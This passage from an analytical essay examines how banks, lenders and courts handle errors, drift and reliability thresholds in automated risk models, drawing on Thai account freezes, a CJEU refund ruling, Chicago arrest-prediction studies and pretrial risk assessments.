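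Thailand has continued the crackdown, closing over 351,000 mule accounts between October 2025 and June 2026 and freezing criminal assets worth 3.6 billion baht, according to Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026). Thairath describes tougher measures planned for August 2026, under which evidence of fraud at one bank would lead to the suspension of the person's accounts at other banks. Officials acknowledged that innocent people might be affected. A mistake would be harder for them to live with because they would have no second account to use while waiting for a correction.

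### Making a block easy to undo

Suppose a customer sends £900 to a new landlord and the bank's model gives the payment a 4% chance of being fraudulent. Given the costs used earlier, refusing it outright would be a mistake, but a short hold might be reasonable. The hold keeps the money where it is while the bank finds out more.

Thai cryptocurrency exchanges use a version of this called a speed bump. According to CryptoPotato's *Thailand Freezes 10,000 Crypto Mule Accounts*, they lock transfers of 50,000 baht (about $1,500) or more for 24 hours and require extra identity checks, including a video check, before releasing the money. Because the lock depends only on the amount, the exchanges don't need to predict who is a criminal, but every honest customer with a large transfer has to wait.

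Because of the ten-second limit, a bank cannot hold a European instant transfer for an hour. To stop a payment, it has to reject it, which leaves the money with the payer, who can try again. Some checks can come earlier. Under the EU regulation, the bank compares the recipient's name with the account number before the payer authorises the transfer, and if they almost match, it shows the payer the name on the account. Customers can also set their own limit on instant transfers, which caps the possible loss without any prediction. Neither measure protects someone who fully believes the scammer and is willing to raise the limit.

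If the bank holds the £900, it should tell the customer straight away how much it is holding, why, and what she can do about it. Thai banks promised to notify customers by text message or app the same night, and Pattaya Mail's *Thailand fast-tracks relief for innocent citizens hit by frozen bank accounts* says the notices would give the exact amount. The reason should be specific enough for the customer to answer. For example, if the bank tells her that the landlord's account is only two days old, she can send her tenancy agreement, but she can't answer a reason as vague as "suspicious activity". The bank has to leave out some of the model's reasoning, because a full account would also help thieves.

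The hold also needs an expiry time, after which the transfer goes through unless somebody decides to keep the hold in place. This reverses the default in the earlier example, where a bank cancels held transfers after an hour unless an analyst releases them. A shortage of analysts then exposes the bank to fraud instead of hurting its customers, so the bank has a good reason to hire more analysts.

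Thai law sets a time limit on freezes, although a long one. According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, the victim has 72 hours after the freeze to file a police complaint, and the freeze then lasts seven days from the complaint. If no further order arrives in that time, the bank can release the money. An innocent recipient could therefore wait ten days without anyone having found evidence against them.

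A human reviewer should normally settle the case well before the hold expires. After the September complaints, Thai banks said they would review cases at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. and 7 p.m., and release innocent people's money within four hours, or one working day at most. Releases had previously taken three to seven days. If the banks could keep these promises, most of the earlier wait was unnecessary. The central bank also planned to release some accounts without waiting for a complaint, which would help people who didn't know how to complain.

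Finally, the bank should compensate customers for the harm done by a wrongful hold. This is fair to the customer, and it gives the bank a stronger financial reason to consider harms such as missed rent when it sets its threshold.

### Who goes without the money in the meantime

Even a quick review takes time, and somebody has to do without the money until it ends. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem on 15 October 2026 in Case C-70/25, *Tukowiecka*, which concerned a fraud that a bank had failed to stop rather than a legitimate payment it had blocked.

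A woman in Poland was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a fake copy of her bank's website. She entered her login details, and the fraudster tricked her into revealing a confirmation code and transferred 3,000 zloty (about €705) out of her account. She told the bank the next day, but it refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent, meaning much more than ordinarily careless.

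The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment immediately even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent, as European Law Blog's *Payment Fraud and Consumer Protection in EU Law* explains. The deadline is the end of the next business day after the bank learns of the payment. The bank can try to recover the money afterwards, but it must prove the negligence. It is exempt from the immediate refund only if the customer reported the payment late, or if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them in writing to the national authority. Lewis Silkin's *CJEU Confirms Immediate Refund Duty For Unauthorised Payments Despite Customer Gross Negligence* (2026) describes the fraud exception as covering fraud by the customer.

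The order of events matters because many disputes never reach a court. The Polish court that referred the case observed that banks generally kept the money and left customers to sue them, instead of suing customers for negligence. Someone who has lost €705 may well decide that a lawsuit isn't worth it, and then the bank's first decision is final. If the bank has to pay first, the bank must decide whether to sue.

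The ruling doesn't cover every scam victim. Victims who make the transfer themselves aren't automatically entitled to a refund under the rules on unauthorised payments, according to Financiarul's *Curtea de Justiție a UE a decis că băncile nu pot amâna*. Under separate British rules in force since October 2024, banks must reimburse many of these victims up to £85,000 unless the victim was grossly negligent, according to LBC. The EU is considering a new payments regulation that would change when a bank may delay a refund.

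The same principle could help people whose money a bank has wrongly frozen. A bank that suspects the account holder of theft can't hand over the full amount, but it could let the holder withdraw enough for food and rent while it investigates. If the suspicion proves correct, the bank loses only a limited sum.

Refunding first may also lead banks to block too many honest payments if the regulator makes them pay for the frauds they miss but not for the honest payments they stop. Suppose the invented firm used to reject most refund claims, so a £380 fraud cost it only £100. If a wrongful block cost it £20, it would do best to block payments with more than a 17% chance of fraud. If it now has to refund the whole £380 and rarely gets the money back, that threshold falls to 5%. If it also had to pay £40 in compensation for each wrongful block, the threshold would rise to about 14%.

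## How fast predictions go out of date, and how soon it shows

A threshold of 5% or 14% is only useful while the model's probabilities are right. If predictions stay accurate for years, a court or lender can test a model thoroughly once, then rely on it. If predictions can fail in weeks and outcomes take months to learn, the model will have decided many cases before anyone finds out that its probabilities are wrong.

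Predictive models can go out of date slowly or quickly. Some hospital models lost little accuracy over eight years, while models trained on one generation of Chicago children overstated the next generation's risk of arrest by more than half. The cause of the change affects both how fast a model fails and whether anyone can see it failing.

### Four kinds of change

In covariate drift, the cases change but the link between their features and the outcome doesn't. Suppose a lender whose customers have mostly been salaried workers starts advertising to students. Its model was trained on data that included few students, but it will still work if income and debt predict repayment for students just as they do for everyone else.

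In concept drift, the relationship between the data and the outcome changes, so the same credit file indicates a different risk. Six months without a missed payment normally suggests that a borrower can afford her debts, but after banks granted payment holidays in 2020, it could just mean that her payments had been paused.

Opponents who adapt also cause concept drift and, unlike a recession, they have a reason to hide the change. The Thai criminals who began spending stolen money at small shops made the spending look like ordinary trade. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, points out that fraudsters try to preserve the statistical profile of legitimate transactions while changing their behavior. They will also respond to whatever the bank does next, so a repaired model may not stay accurate for long.

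Finally, a system's decisions can change the outcomes it predicts, an effect called performativity. On a three-year £10,000 loan at 9% interest, a borrower pays £318 a month. If a lender's model rates her as risky, the lender might charge 18%, which raises the payment to £362. If the extra £44 a month pushes her into default, her default will look like evidence that the model was right.

In *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, Zezulka and Genin (2025) give the example of an employment office that predicts who will be out of work for a long time. In Swiss records, they found that high-risk workers were less likely to get places on the most effective training programmes, although these workers stood to gain the most. If an office withholds training from people with high risk scores because it expects the places to be wasted, many of those people will stay unemployed and the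 scores will look accurate.

A self-defeating prediction of low risk is easier to notice, because doctors who relied on a model like the one that rated asthma patients low-risk would soon see some of those patients get much worse. Zezulka and Genin recommend predicting what would happen to a person under each available decision, such as with and without training, instead of predicting a single outcome.

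### Two generations in Chicago

Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, tested how well models trained on one group of people predict arrests in a group born later. They used data on 1,057 people from a long-running study of children in Chicago neighbourhoods. The older group was born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger group was born 6 to 17 years later, in the mid-1990s. The researchers trained models on the older group to predict whether a person would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied them to the younger group.

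They tried four methods, from ordinary logistic regression to random forests, which combine many decision trees. They also tried two sets of predictors. The short set had six well-known risk factors: sex, race, self-control, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. The long set had 35, adding factors such as anxiety, aggression, household income and neighbourhood crime. The table shows the two models the paper reports in most detail.

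| Model | AUC, older group | AUC, younger group | Overprediction for younger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six predictors | 0.726 | 0.669 | 89% |
| 35 predictors | 0.730 | 0.712 | 56% |

Both models were well calibrated for the older group. In the younger group, police arrested only about 21% of the people to whom the six-predictor model gave a 40% risk. For the 35-predictor model, the figure was about 26%.

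Adding predictors helped, but a court that compared the larger model's probabilities with a fixed threshold would still have treated as high-risk many people whose real risk was well below it. A validation study that reported only the AUC would not have revealed this problem, because the larger model's AUC barely fell.

The overprediction also fell when the researchers added an arrest at 17 or 18 as a predictor of arrests from ages 19 to 24, to about 67% with the short set of predictors and 35% with the long one. Extra neighbourhood statistics made no difference, and neither did leaving out drug arrests. The models overpredicted in every racial group the researchers examined, so the problem was not simply racial bias.

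Arrests had become rarer, but the weights of some predictors had changed as well, so a court could not correct the model just by scaling down every prediction. Other things being equal, children of first-generation immigrants had a lower risk of arrest in the older group but a higher risk in the younger group. Having a single caregiver mattered much more in the younger group, while sex and self-control mattered about equally in both.

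The ranking of people also changed. The researchers used the old models to list the riskiest quarter of the younger group, then made a second list using models trained on the younger group itself. On average, the two lists shared only 53% of their members. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because the newer models were trained on only part of a sample of 1,057 people. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the overprediction, which appeared with every method.

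The study followed ordinary Chicago children, not defendants, and courts' tools usually cover periods much shorter than seven years. When Montana and colleagues shortened the period to ages 22 to 24 and used arrests from 17 to 21 as a predictor, the models still overpredicted. But nobody knows whether the error would be as large among people who already have a case in court, and they recommend testing that next. They also note that many of the declines in arrests have since levelled off or reversed, so the next outdated tool could underpredict. Judges who formed their views during the crime wave of the early 1990s may also overestimate the risk of arrest.

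Courts often keep a tool for longer than the gap between these two groups. According to Montana and colleagues, tools commonly go ten or even fifteen years without an update, and the New York City agency that assesses defendants before trial used one from 2003 until 2020 without updating it. Robert Sampson, one of the paper's authors, also discusses this example in an essay for Vital City, a New York policy journal, and suggests that models in places with less money may be even more outdated. He doesn't say how inaccurate the New York tool had become, so we can only suspect from its age that it was failing.

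Social change of this kind is slow enough to detect. A court that compared predicted and actual rates every year or two would probably notice them diverging, at least among the defendants it released, and a court in New York would have had seventeen years to make the comparison.

### Credit scores during the payment holidays

Lenders had far less time in 2020. The government relief that inflated credit scores in Khoei's study of car loans also distorted the records lenders needed to correct their models.

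Suppose 100 borrowers lose their jobs and 30 of them would normally miss payments. If payment holidays reduce that to 5, a model trained on that year's data will learn that losing a job adds little risk of missed payments. It will greatly underestimate that risk when the holidays end, even though its data are recent and every record is accurate.

*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) used Brazilian records from the credit bureau Experian to study a model that predicts whether a consumer will pay a debt 30 days late. Several measures of drift diverged after March 2020. The paper offers longer payment terms and lower interest rates as a speculative explanation.

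*Augmenting Bankruptcy Prediction using Reported Behavior of Corporate Restructuring* (2024) reports that, in more than half of the results, models predicted company bankruptcies better on data from just before and after the start of the pandemic than on the ordinary test data. The paper calls this contrary to common sense. Government support and delayed debt payments probably prevented many bankruptcies in 2020 and 2021. If a model does well while the government is keeping most borrowers solvent, that should give a lender little reassurance.

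Training a model on data from a shock can also make its later predictions too extreme. In *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2024), a jump in mortgage defaults in 2020 led every model compared to predict very high worst-case losses for 2021, although the jump lasted only one year.

Giving a model data about the economy does not always keep its predictions accurate when conditions change. In *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, Yew Lee Tan (2026) trained models on American mortgages from a boom and tested them on mortgages from the financial crisis. The default rates in the two periods differed by a factor of seven. Adding two public economic series as ordinary inputs made the predictions worse. A likely reason is that the economy varied too little during the boom for the models to learn how a slump affects defaults.

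Tan got better results by using the same two series to adjust how the model summarised each borrower's history. In the confirmatory test, this raised the AUC by 0.006 to 0.013, a small improvement. Payment holidays distorted the outcomes of loans from 2020 and 2021. For those loans, the gain was a quarter to a third as large in one dataset, and in the other it remained against only one of the two comparison models.

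### When thieves change their methods

Card-fraud investigators have time to check only a few of the riskiest transactions, so the outcomes a firm learns quickly come from an unusual group of payments. The firm learns about most of the others later, once customers have had time to complain. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) describe this problem in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*. They trained one model on the investigators' findings and another on the delayed outcomes, and combining the two made the alerts more precise. Their later paper, *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, demonstrated the effects of drift in more than 75 million transactions over three years.

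*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses the same pair of models and describes the one trained on investigators' findings as very important for dealing with drift. But investigators don't check transactions that look safe, so that model learns nothing from the fraud among them.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that a delay unrelated to the model's decision or the true outcome only makes the firm's estimate of the model's accuracy out of date. Missing outcomes for blocked payments bias the estimate as well.

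Suppose thieves find a new method, so the example payment firm's model catches 60% of fraudulent payments instead of 90%. Honest customers have also changed their habits, so the model wrongly flags 2% of their payments instead of 1%.

| Each day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 900 | 600 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 400 |
| Honest payments blocked | 9,990 | 19,980 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 2.9% |
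| Result compared with blocking nothing | £142,200 gain | £171,600 loss |

The missed frauds now cost £152,000 a day and the wrongful blocks £399,600, a total of £551,600. Blocking nothing would cost £380,000 a day. If nobody notices for 45 days, the firm will lose £7.7 million more than if it had blocked nothing, and it will block about 899,000 honest payments, twice as many as it would have blocked before.

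Most of the damage comes from the wrongful blocks. If the thieves had changed their method but honest customers had kept their habits, the model would still save £28,200 a day. If only the wrongful blocks had doubled, it would lose £57,600 a day. A firm that tracks its fraud losses but not its wrongful blocks could miss the larger problem.

The firm also needs to know how often such a change happens. Suppose it happens every 100 days, and each time the firm takes 45 days to notice and repair the model. The firm gains £7.8 million in the 55 good days and loses £7.7 million in the 45 bad ones, so it ends up about where it would have been without a model. If it could notice and repair the model in ten days, it would be about £11.1 million better off every 100 days than without a model.

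### Models that aged slowly

Some models keep performing well even when conditions change sharply. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) describes a model that predicted an infection patients can catch in hospital. The model performed slightly better during the Covid-19 pandemic than before. The suggested reason is that extra precautions prevented many infections inside the hospital, so a larger share of the remaining cases were easier to predict.

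*Predicting Consumer Default* (2019) reports that a conventional credit score became much worse at ranking borrowers during the 2007–2009 recession, while a deep-learning model remained stable. Even so, actual defaults seem to have been somewhat higher than the deep-learning model predicted at the height of the recession. The paper tested its own model on past data, which is easier than predicting live.

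*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured ageing over a longer period, using American hospital records from 2005 onwards to predict suicide attempts. It compared old models with new ones trained in the year of the test, and measured ageing as the share of the AUC above 0.5 (the level of guessing) that the old models had lost. The last column applies these losses to a new model with an AUC of 0.80.

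| Training method | Loss after eight years | AUC if a new model scores 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues' method, designed to withstand drift | 7.7% | 0.78 |
| All past years together | 12.1% | 0.76 |
| One year only | Over 17% | Under 0.75 |

These losses are modest, but they concern only ranking. An eight-year-old model might be good enough for a hospital that just needs to find its 100 riskiest patients. A lender that compares each probability with a break-even threshold would also need evidence about calibration.

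How fast a model goes out of date also depends on its design. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) compared neural networks on school portraits, product reviews and scientific papers, so its results only hint at what would happen in courts or banks. In telling male from female portraits, the most accurate networks fell from about 93% accuracy to an average of 79% on portraits from later years, while a small, simple network lost only 7 percentage points. On scientific papers, most models lost about the same amount, roughly 3 points.

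Holzinger and Colletti conclude that a model's initial accuracy doesn't predict how well it will keep that accuracy, so buyers have good reason to ask vendors for results from later years. But the simple network started at only 69% on the portraits, so it was still much less accurate on later years than the networks that lost accuracy faster.

### What a firm can see before the outcomes arrive

A firm can't wait for every outcome before looking for drift, so it usually monitors what it can measure immediately, such as the features of new cases and the model's scores. A common measure is the population stability index. The firm divides the scores into bands and calculates each band's share of cases in an earlier period and now. For each band, it multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds up the results. Financial firms often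 treat a total above 0.2 as a significant shift, but Solozobov says this rule of thumb lacks a theoretical basis.

This index can stay low despite a very important change. In the payments example, the share of payments the model flags rises from 1.1% to 2.1%. With just two bands, flagged and unflagged, the index is about 0.006, because nearly all payments are in the same band as before. A simple daily count of blocked payments would be much more useful, since it would jump from 10,890 to 20,580.

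The number of blocks alone wouldn't reveal the thieves' new method. If detection fell to 60% and nothing else changed, blocks would drop by less than 3%, to 10,590, which could easily be mistaken for a quiet day.

Solozobov, an independent researcher, tested three monitors on 590,540 online transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. The monitors tracked the features, the scores and the model's uncertainty. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days and then deliberately altered the later data. When he added noise to some features, the monitors detected it in every 30-day period.

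In another test he relabelled a growing share of the frauds as honest and left the features alone. The model's measured performance collapsed, but the three monitors gave exactly the same readings as without the relabelling, because they use only the features and the scores, and neither had changed. The experiment clearly illustrates this limit, but it can't show how often real fraud changes in this way.

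Some software estimates a model's accuracy from the probabilities the model assigns, so the firm doesn't have to wait for outcomes. But this works only if the model is well calibrated, and drift can destroy its calibration. Solozobov warns that the estimates then tend to be too optimistic.

A firm can also estimate the total from the outcomes that arrive first, but the estimate will be wrong if the usual delay changes. Suppose customers normally report 20% of frauds within a week, so 40 reports imply about 200 frauds. If victims take longer to notice a new scam and report only 5% in the first week, 200 frauds will produce ten reports. The firm will estimate that there were only 50, and fraud will seem to be falling. A rise in complaints or successful appeals can also warn the firm, but only if the people affected know that something has happened to them.

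Monitors raise false alarms too. When the lender starts advertising to students, its applicants' features will shift at once, whether or not its predictions get worse. Staff who keep investigating harmless changes may stop taking the alarms seriously.

### Retraining and fresh evidence

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on newer data, but the firm has to decide how much old data to keep. Using only the latest data can leave too little to learn from. In the study by Xiong and colleagues, models trained on a single year of data had an average AUC of 0.763 when tested on that year, compared with 0.800 for models trained on all the data up to then. Montana and colleagues suggest giving recent records more weight without discarding the old ones.

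Retraining can also preserve the model's mistakes. If the payment firm records every uncontested block as a fraud, the new model will learn to repeat many of the wrongful blocks. Retraining takes time too, because regulated firms have to check a new model before using it. According to Solozobov, confirming a suspected problem can take six months or more once this delay is added to the wait for outcomes.

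The payment firm could get evidence faster by extending its random checks of allowed payments to blocked ones. Suppose its analysts review 200 randomly chosen blocked payments a day, at a cost of £1,000. Among the 400 payments reviewed over two days, they would normally find about 33 frauds, but after the change they would find about 12. The firm could therefore detect the problem within days instead of waiting 45. This assumes that the analysts can tell which payments are fraudulent, perhaps by calling the customers.

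In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, Deng (2026) uses random checks to decide when a model may act alone. Deng first proves that past outcomes can't guarantee a model's current error rate unless the firm makes some assumption about how fast things change. Without one, the same records up to today could fit a case where every payment the model is now approving is honest or a case where every one is fraudulent, so no analysis of the records could show which is true.

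Under Deng's rule, the firm states in advance how fast the error rate might rise and multiplies this by the average age of its checks. It adds the result to a cautious upper estimate of the error rate found in those checks. The model may decide a group of cases on its own only if the total is within the firm's limit.

For example, suppose the firm accepts at most 1% fraud among the payments its model approves, and assumes that the rate could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day. If its checks are 45 days old on average, it has to allow 0.45 points for drift, which lowers the limit to 0.55%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that limit, it needs about 540 checked payments with no fraud among them, compared with about 300 if it assumed no drift. Deng's full method needs more, because it tests many thresholds repeatedly. If the checks were 100 days old on average, the allowance for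 drift would use up the whole 1%, and no number of checks would be enough.

Deng tried the rule on three public datasets with simulated checks. Assuming no drift, the rule let the models decide 67% to 84% of cases, but people still had to look at 24% to 46%, because the checks also take analysts' time. A firm that runs too few checks has to wait longer before it can automate anything, while too many checks use up the time that automation was supposed to save.

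The rule is much stricter for a lender that waits a year for outcomes. At the same assumed rate of change, it would have to allow 3.65 percentage points for drift. The lender could assume slower change in normal times, but it would have had trouble defending that in the spring of 2020.

Courts face a more basic obstacle, because they can get fresh evidence about the people their models would detain only by releasing some of them.

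## How reliable a model must be to decide alone

A court or lender can use fresh evidence about a model only if it has decided which results would be good enough. It will most likely have the model's accuracy and AUC, but a model can score fairly well on both and still be unfit to decide alone.

Accuracy made the payment firm that blocked nothing look good, and it can mislead a court in the same way. In *Case Study*, Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020) examined the records of 415,614 people in Los Angeles, each with more than one misdemeanour case or jail booking. Only 4.4% had another in the first half of 2017, so a program predicting that nobody would return would have been 95.6% accurate.

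AUC has a different weakness. It compares people who had the outcome with people who didn't, so it doesn't reflect how common the outcome is. Suppose a tool flags 60% of the defendants who go on to have a new arrest and 20% of those who don't. In a county where 30% of released defendants have a new arrest, 56% of the people it flags will have one. In a county where the rate is 5%, only 14% will. The AUC could be the same in both counties, but detaining everyone the tool flags would be a much worse policy in the second.

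*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) reports AUCs of 0.67 to 0.70 for the Public Safety Assessment in Kentucky. In Bernalillo County, a 2021 study found AUCs of 0.64 for both missed court dates and new offences, and 0.57 for new violent offences. Severson and Ferguson later found 0.58 to 0.69 there. All of these figures are better than guessing, but a judge can't tell from them whether a score of 5 is a good enough reason to jail someone. A court needs more demanding tests to decide that.

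### Precision above the break-even probability

An institution can measure a model's precision by following up the cases the model flagged and calculating what share turned out as predicted. The model passes if that share is above the break-even probability, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A court can also work backwards from the model's precision to find how bad a missed offence would have to be to justify detention.

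Suppose 25% of the defendants a model flags would offend if released. For every 100 people flagged, detaining them all would prevent 25 offences and wrongly detain 75 people. If M is the harm of a missed offence and W is the harm of a wrongful detention, detention makes sense on cost grounds only if

25 × M ≥ 75 × W, that is, M ≥ 3 × W.

Detention is justified only if a missed offence is at least three times as bad as a wrongful detention. This threshold favours detention because it assumes that jail prevents every offence and does no harm to the 25 people who would have offended. If jail harms them as much as it harms the other 75, the court has to weigh 100 detentions against 25 offences, and the ratio rises to four.

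The ratio varies widely among real groups of defendants. Severson and colleagues studied 10,872 felony cases in two New Mexico judicial districts. About 8% of defendants with the lowest score for new offences had a new arrest or charge before their case ended, compared with about 40% of those with the highest score. Preliminary figures in *Superior Court of California Pretrial Data* (2026) show that 2,425 of the 7,946 cases San Francisco's pretrial service handled in 2025 involved a new arrest.

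| Group | Share with the predicted event | Minimum harm of a missed event, as a multiple of a wrongful detention |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, lowest score | 8% | 11.5 |
| Harris County, violence flag | 10.2% | 8.8 |
| San Francisco, all clients in 2025 | 30.5% | 2.3 |
| New Mexico, highest score | About 40% | 1.5 |
| Los Angeles, 150 highest-ranked people | 73% | 0.4 |

The Harris County figure covers only violent arrests, while a new arrest in San Francisco could be for shoplifting, so a ratio of 8.8 may be easier to accept in Harris County than 2.3 in San Francisco. *How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026) points out that many studies of pretrial rearrest combine everything from serious felonies to petty misdemeanours. A court can't sensibly choose one ratio for such a wide range of offences.

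If a model's precision is below the break-even probability, putting a person in charge won't make the same policy worthwhile. The court needs a higher threshold or a milder action, such as sending a reminder.

### Who sets the ratio

Every detention threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a missed offence and the harm of a wrongful detention, even if nobody chose that ratio. A court that detains everyone above a 25% risk treats a missed offence as three times as bad.

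Skog and Lacoe report in *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* that the city's courts, sheriff and district attorney helped write the policy that turns scores into recommendations to the judge. Such officials know local conditions, but they are likely to be criticized when a released defendant commits a crime and unlikely to be criticized for jailing someone who would have behaved. An elected legislature or council has a better claim to set the ratio, if it does so in public and before anyone knows which defendants will be affected. A software vendor has no good claim, but it will set the ratio in practice if a court accepts its default threshold.

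Some people would object to weighing a defendant's liberty against the prevention of crime. Wrongly detained defendants are harmed by a policy that mainly benefits others, and on this view the state may not jail 75 people who would have done nothing wrong in order to prevent 25 crimes. The usual reply is that courts already jail people because of the risk they pose, which implies some acceptable ratio of wrongful detentions to prevented crimes even if nobody states it. The victims of released defendants didn't agree to be harmed either.

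A court can take both points seriously by using the ratio only to rule detention out. If a policy does more harm than good even on its supporters' own figures, nobody should defend it. If the policy passes this test, the court still has to ask whether the state may detain this person for something he hasn't done. Many policies might fail it, since the people in Stevenson and Mayson's survey thought that even short detention did grave harm.

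### 109 people out of 150

The Los Angeles ranking has by far the highest precision in the table, but it would be a poor basis for detention. The City Attorney's office wanted to help people who kept returning with new misdemeanour cases. Its staff intended to prepare social-service plans in advance so that a prosecutor could offer, for example, treatment instead of an ordinary sentence. Each plan takes a lot of work, and 150 seemed manageable.

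Rodolfa and colleagues trained models on the office's records from 1995 onwards to find the 150 people most likely to have a new case or booking within six months. Of the 150 ranked highest at the start of 2017, 109 (73%) returned by the end of June, about sixteen times the base rate of 4.4%. The researchers then made predictions for the second half of the year before they had any data on it. When the records arrived in 2018, 104 of the 150 (69%) had returned. The second test is more convincing because no information about the outcomes could have leaked into the model.

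The office would use a plan only if the person came back. For the 41 people on the first list who didn't return, a mistaken prediction would only have wasted some staff time. The people the model missed had the most to lose, because they might have benefited from a plan.

To prevent the same returns by detention, the city would have had to jail all 150 people for up to six months. The minimum ratio of 0.4 is harder to meet than it sounds, because the predicted event is any new booking or misdemeanour case, which may be trivial and depends partly on where police patrol. Few people would say that a petty theft does 0.4 times as much harm as half a year in jail. Detention would also have prevented only 109 of 18,374 returns, or 0.6%.

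Even the case for offering help depends on whether the plans do some good, and Rodolfa and colleagues say the office should test this regularly. They also acknowledge that the wrong agency could misuse the system. An institution should therefore approve a model for one particular action and test it again before using it for another.

### Calibration on recent local cases

To test calibration, an institution groups recent cases by predicted risk and compares the predicted and actual rates in each group, paying most attention to the groups near the threshold.

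The cases should come from the place where the model will be used, because a model that works in one place may not work in another. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) describes models trained on records from Broward County, Florida, and from Kentucky. Models trained on one place's records tended to do worse in the other, and the researchers concluded that courts should use locally trained models and update them.

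A single factor in a score can fail to predict outcomes in a particular place. In Bernalillo County, Severson and Ferguson found that the age factors in the scales for new offences and violence had almost no connection with the outcomes. A 20-year-old there could still get a violence flag because of age, when a 21-year-old with the same record would not.

Many courts lack the records to check whether a risk score is reliable for their own defendants. Twelve of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts now use the Public Safety Assessment. Severson and colleagues started with 53,268 potential cases, but only two of the six districts they examined had reliable enough court and jail data for the main analysis. In those two, the scores did separate defendants by risk. For example, 90% of people with the lowest risk score for missing court appeared as required, against 48.5% of those with the highest.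 A judge in another district can infer very little from this about whether the same score carries the same risk there.

Judges who use a risk tool well can make it look inaccurate, as *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL* (Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen, 2020) explains. If the scores are good and judges jail the most dangerous high scorers, the high scorers they release will be relatively safe. A low rate of new offences among these released high scorers therefore doesn't prove that their scores were too high. But a court that can't tell whether the scores were too high or the judges chose well has no basis for letting the tool decide alone. Until someone settles that question or recalibrates the scores, a judge may treat the ranking as one piece of information, without applying a fixed threshold.

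### Error rates by group

Before it compares groups, an institution has to decide which kind of error does the harm. For detention, the main concern is false positives, so a court should compare what share of the harmless people in each group the model flags. For the Los Angeles plans, Rodolfa and colleagues compared recall, the share of returning people who were on the model's list. Because the list had only 150 places, recall was very low for every group, at 0.66% for white people and 0.81% for the group with the highest figure. The list clearly underrepresented Hispanic people.

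The researchers then tried a different threshold for each group. Balancing recall within the same 150 places lowered precision by only two percentage points, to 70.7%. Alternatively, the office could keep the original list and add people from underrepresented groups, which would require 218 or 228 plans, depending on the definition of balance. The trade-off was small in this case but may be larger elsewhere. Using race to set thresholds also raises legal questions.

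Evidence on bias in pretrial tools is patchy. California law requires a validation study to measure any bias by gender, race or ethnicity, according to Sonoma County's *Sonoma SB 36 County PSA Validation* (2023). In New Mexico, Severson and colleagues couldn't compare results by race or ethnicity because those data were missing for 64.6% of the sample. Greiner and colleagues made the comparison in McLean County, but the results were inconclusive. Severson and Ferguson found that in Bernalillo County, the scores for missed court dates and new offences worked about equally well across racial groups, but the violence flag performed poorly for Black defendants.

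Wang, Han and colleagues also compared calibration between groups in Kentucky. Two interpretable models roughly passed the test for Black and white defendants and for men and women. The Public Safety Assessment's score for new offences failed at its higher values, which are the most likely to lead to detention. The test was somewhat unfair to the assessment because it used convictions over two years, which is longer than most cases take.

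When the predicted outcome is more common in one group than another, no calibrated tool can equalise every error rate between them, so a gap in error rates doesn't always mean that the model is defective. The institution should say which gap it accepts and why. If a flag works poorly for one group, it shouldn't trigger a decision automatically. A court with no data on race can't claim that its flags work well for every racial group.

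### Enough checked cases

Suppose an analyst checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or 4.9%. We can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. When an analyst finds no errors, three divided by the number of checks approximates this upper limit. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

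Small reviews give much weaker evidence of a tool's error rate. In May 2026, San Francisco's Budget and Legislative Analyst published a report that drew on a review of 22 Public Safety Assessments, and the Superior Court objected to the small sample. A random sample of 22 with no errors would show only that the error rate was below about 13%. A sample that size with some errors would also leave a wide range of possible rates, so critics of a tool need enough cases too.

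The 300 checks also have to include enough of each kind of decision. The invented payment firm blocks about 1% of payments, so a random sample of 300 would contain about three blocks, too few to reliably reveal a high rate of wrongful blocks. The firm should sample blocked and allowed payments separately. If it wants the same assurance for each of four customer groups, it needs 300 checks in each.

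Rare predictions make this especially hard. More than 90% of the people booked into jail in Pierce County, Washington, scored between 1 and 3 on the six-point scale for violence, according to Advancing Pretrial, APPR's website. A small county might need years to collect enough high scores to test.

An institution that can check only some kinds of decisions can let the model make only those decisions alone. A court, for example, would allow automatic releases but not automatic detentions, because it has no comparable way to check detentions.

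### Evidence newer than the pace of change

A large set of checks loses value as it ages. Policy Research published *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* in February 2025, but its 4,570 cases dated from June 2018 to December 2021. Even the newest were more than three years old, and some of the cases came from the pandemic.

Whether that is too old depends on how fast the error rate can rise. The allowance for drift in Deng's rule can also be used to calculate when a model should stop deciding alone. Suppose a lender's latest checks put its model's error rate two percentage points below the limit. That margin will last 20 months if the rate can rise by 0.1 points a month, but only four months if it can rise by half a point a month, as it might in a recession.

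The model's authority should lapse when the margin runs out, unless the lender has new results by then. This gives the lender a reason to pay for regular checks.

### Stability across equally good models

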